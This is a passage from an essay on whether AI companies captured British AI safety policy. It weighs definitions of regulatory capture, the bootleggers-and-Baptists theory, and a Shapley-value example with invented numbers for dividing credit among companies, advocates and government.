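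*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of capture, under which a policy must go against the public interest and industry influence must have caused it. A bad policy that ministers chose by themselves is therefore not capture, even if companies benefit, and neither is a sensible policy that companies persuaded ministers to adopt. Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement desirable because regulators need technical knowledge.

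None of the British cases clearly meets both conditions. The companies kept their weights from the government, but this may have made the public safer, since every extra copy is another target for thieves. The absence of a testing law is easier to describe as contrary to the public interest, particularly after the missed tests of 2024 and 2026, but the evidence that companies caused it is weak. The strongest candidate for company influence is the later fear that Britain would lose access to models if it passed a law. Wei and colleagues count implicit threats as a form of industry influence, but much of this threat came from the American government.

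They also interviewed 17 experts about American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none. These figures measure attributed influence, which has the usual drawbacks, and they cover the United States, not the UK. But they suggest that looking only for a company lobbyist who asked Sunak to drop a bill would miss agenda-setting, the route the experts mentioned most.

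*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) covers Britain more directly. Birhane, Angius and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-six of the articles came from the months around the Bletchley summit and the EU's final negotiations on its AI Act. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, which limits what the total can show. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that experts had compiled on capture. The coding also involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

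One of their categories is a government that adopts the industry's framing. This could include a minister who had always believed that early laws harm innovation, whereas Wei and colleagues would want evidence that a company had influenced him. The stricter definition is more useful for Britain, where ministers favoured light regulation before they met the chief executives.

Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and executives who make them, since a firm that sells or publishes open models benefits if people distrust the rules its rivals propose.

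### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains how companies and campaigners can support the same policy for different reasons. His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate or like each other.

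Yandle noticed that companies did not always oppose costly regulation and sometimes feared that economists would succeed in abolishing it. A well-designed rule could protect them from competitors while the public believed it served only the public interest.

Licensing for frontier models fits this theory well. Advocates wanted it to prevent catastrophes, and a company such as OpenAI could have gained if smaller rivals struggled to qualify. The theory also helps explain why AISI, which both the companies and the advocates have supported, has survived two changes of prime minister. Yandle thought rules with both kinds of supporter were hard to remove.

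Other parts of the British story fit less well. Voluntary testing did not shut anyone out of the market, so it is hard to see what the bootleggers gained beyond a better reputation and some free expertise. In 2023 large companies and moral campaigners both publicly supported compulsory testing, but ministers disagreed and did not introduce it.

The roles also overlapped more than in Yandle's example. Company researchers frightened officials with worries that seem to have been sincere, and two of the advocates' main donors had invested in Anthropic. Someone in that position can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude", which seems right for these cases. The theory is a good reminder that agreement does not prove a shared motive, but it cannot show whose support mattered.

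### Dividing the credit: an example with invented numbers

Even with perfect information, there would be more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between two groups. Suppose that the chance of Britain setting up a testing body depended on which groups pressed for it. The following numbers are invented and are not estimates of what happened:

- With neither group, the chance is 0.1.
- With the companies alone, it is 0.4.
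- With the advocates alone, it is 0.3.
- With both, it is 0.7.

Together the groups raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. The usual measure of a group's counterfactual influence is the value of the world with the group minus its value without it (Sempere 2019, *Shapley values*). Without the companies the chance would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, so their influence is 0.4. Without the advocates it would fall to 0.4, so theirs is 0.3.

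Those two figures add up to 0.7, more than the whole gain, because the groups are more effective together. Separately they would add 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present. Removing either group loses that 0.1, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the double counting. It imagines the groups arriving one after the other, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

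| Order of arrival | Companies add | Advocates add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies first | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Advocates first | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.6 and divide the credit for the gain, which is useful if two donors each funded one of the groups and want to avoid both claiming the same success. The figures of 0.4 and 0.3 measure how much less likely the testing body would have been if one group had not taken part and everyone else had behaved the same. A historian interested in counterfactual influence would use these.

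The difference can be much larger when either group would have been enough. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.1 with neither group, 0.6 with either alone and 0.7 with both. Removing one group lowers the chance by only 0.1, so each looks almost irrelevant, even though together they raised it by 0.6. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.3. Sunak's awareness of extreme risk may have been like this, since he would probably have heard the warning from someone else if the companies had kept quiet.

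### The government's own aims

Sunak and his successors had their own aims, which the example overlooks by treating the government only as something the two groups act on. When asked at the summit why testing was voluntary, Sunak said "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. He also wanted Britain to lead on AI. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, counted the attendance of senior politicians and technology executives among Sunak's successes.

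Growth was another constant aim. The Institute for Government noted that when Sunak announced AISI, he also announced measures to pursue AI's opportunities, including £2.5 billion for computing power. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that in February 2025, at about the time Labour's ministers changed the institute's focus to security, they signed an agreement with Anthropic on improving public services. A government with these aims had reasons to want both a testing body and good relations with the companies, regardless of what the companies or safety advocates asked for.

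Adding the government to the invented example changes the shares considerably. Suppose that a testing body is possible only if ministers want one, and that the original four figures apply when they do. Averaging over all six orders of arrival gives the government about 0.38, the companies 0.18 and the advocates 0.13. The companies' share falls by almost half, even though they did nothing differently and their absence would still lower the chance of a testing body by 0.4, the same counterfactual figure as before. A share of the credit therefore depends on who else is included in the calculation.
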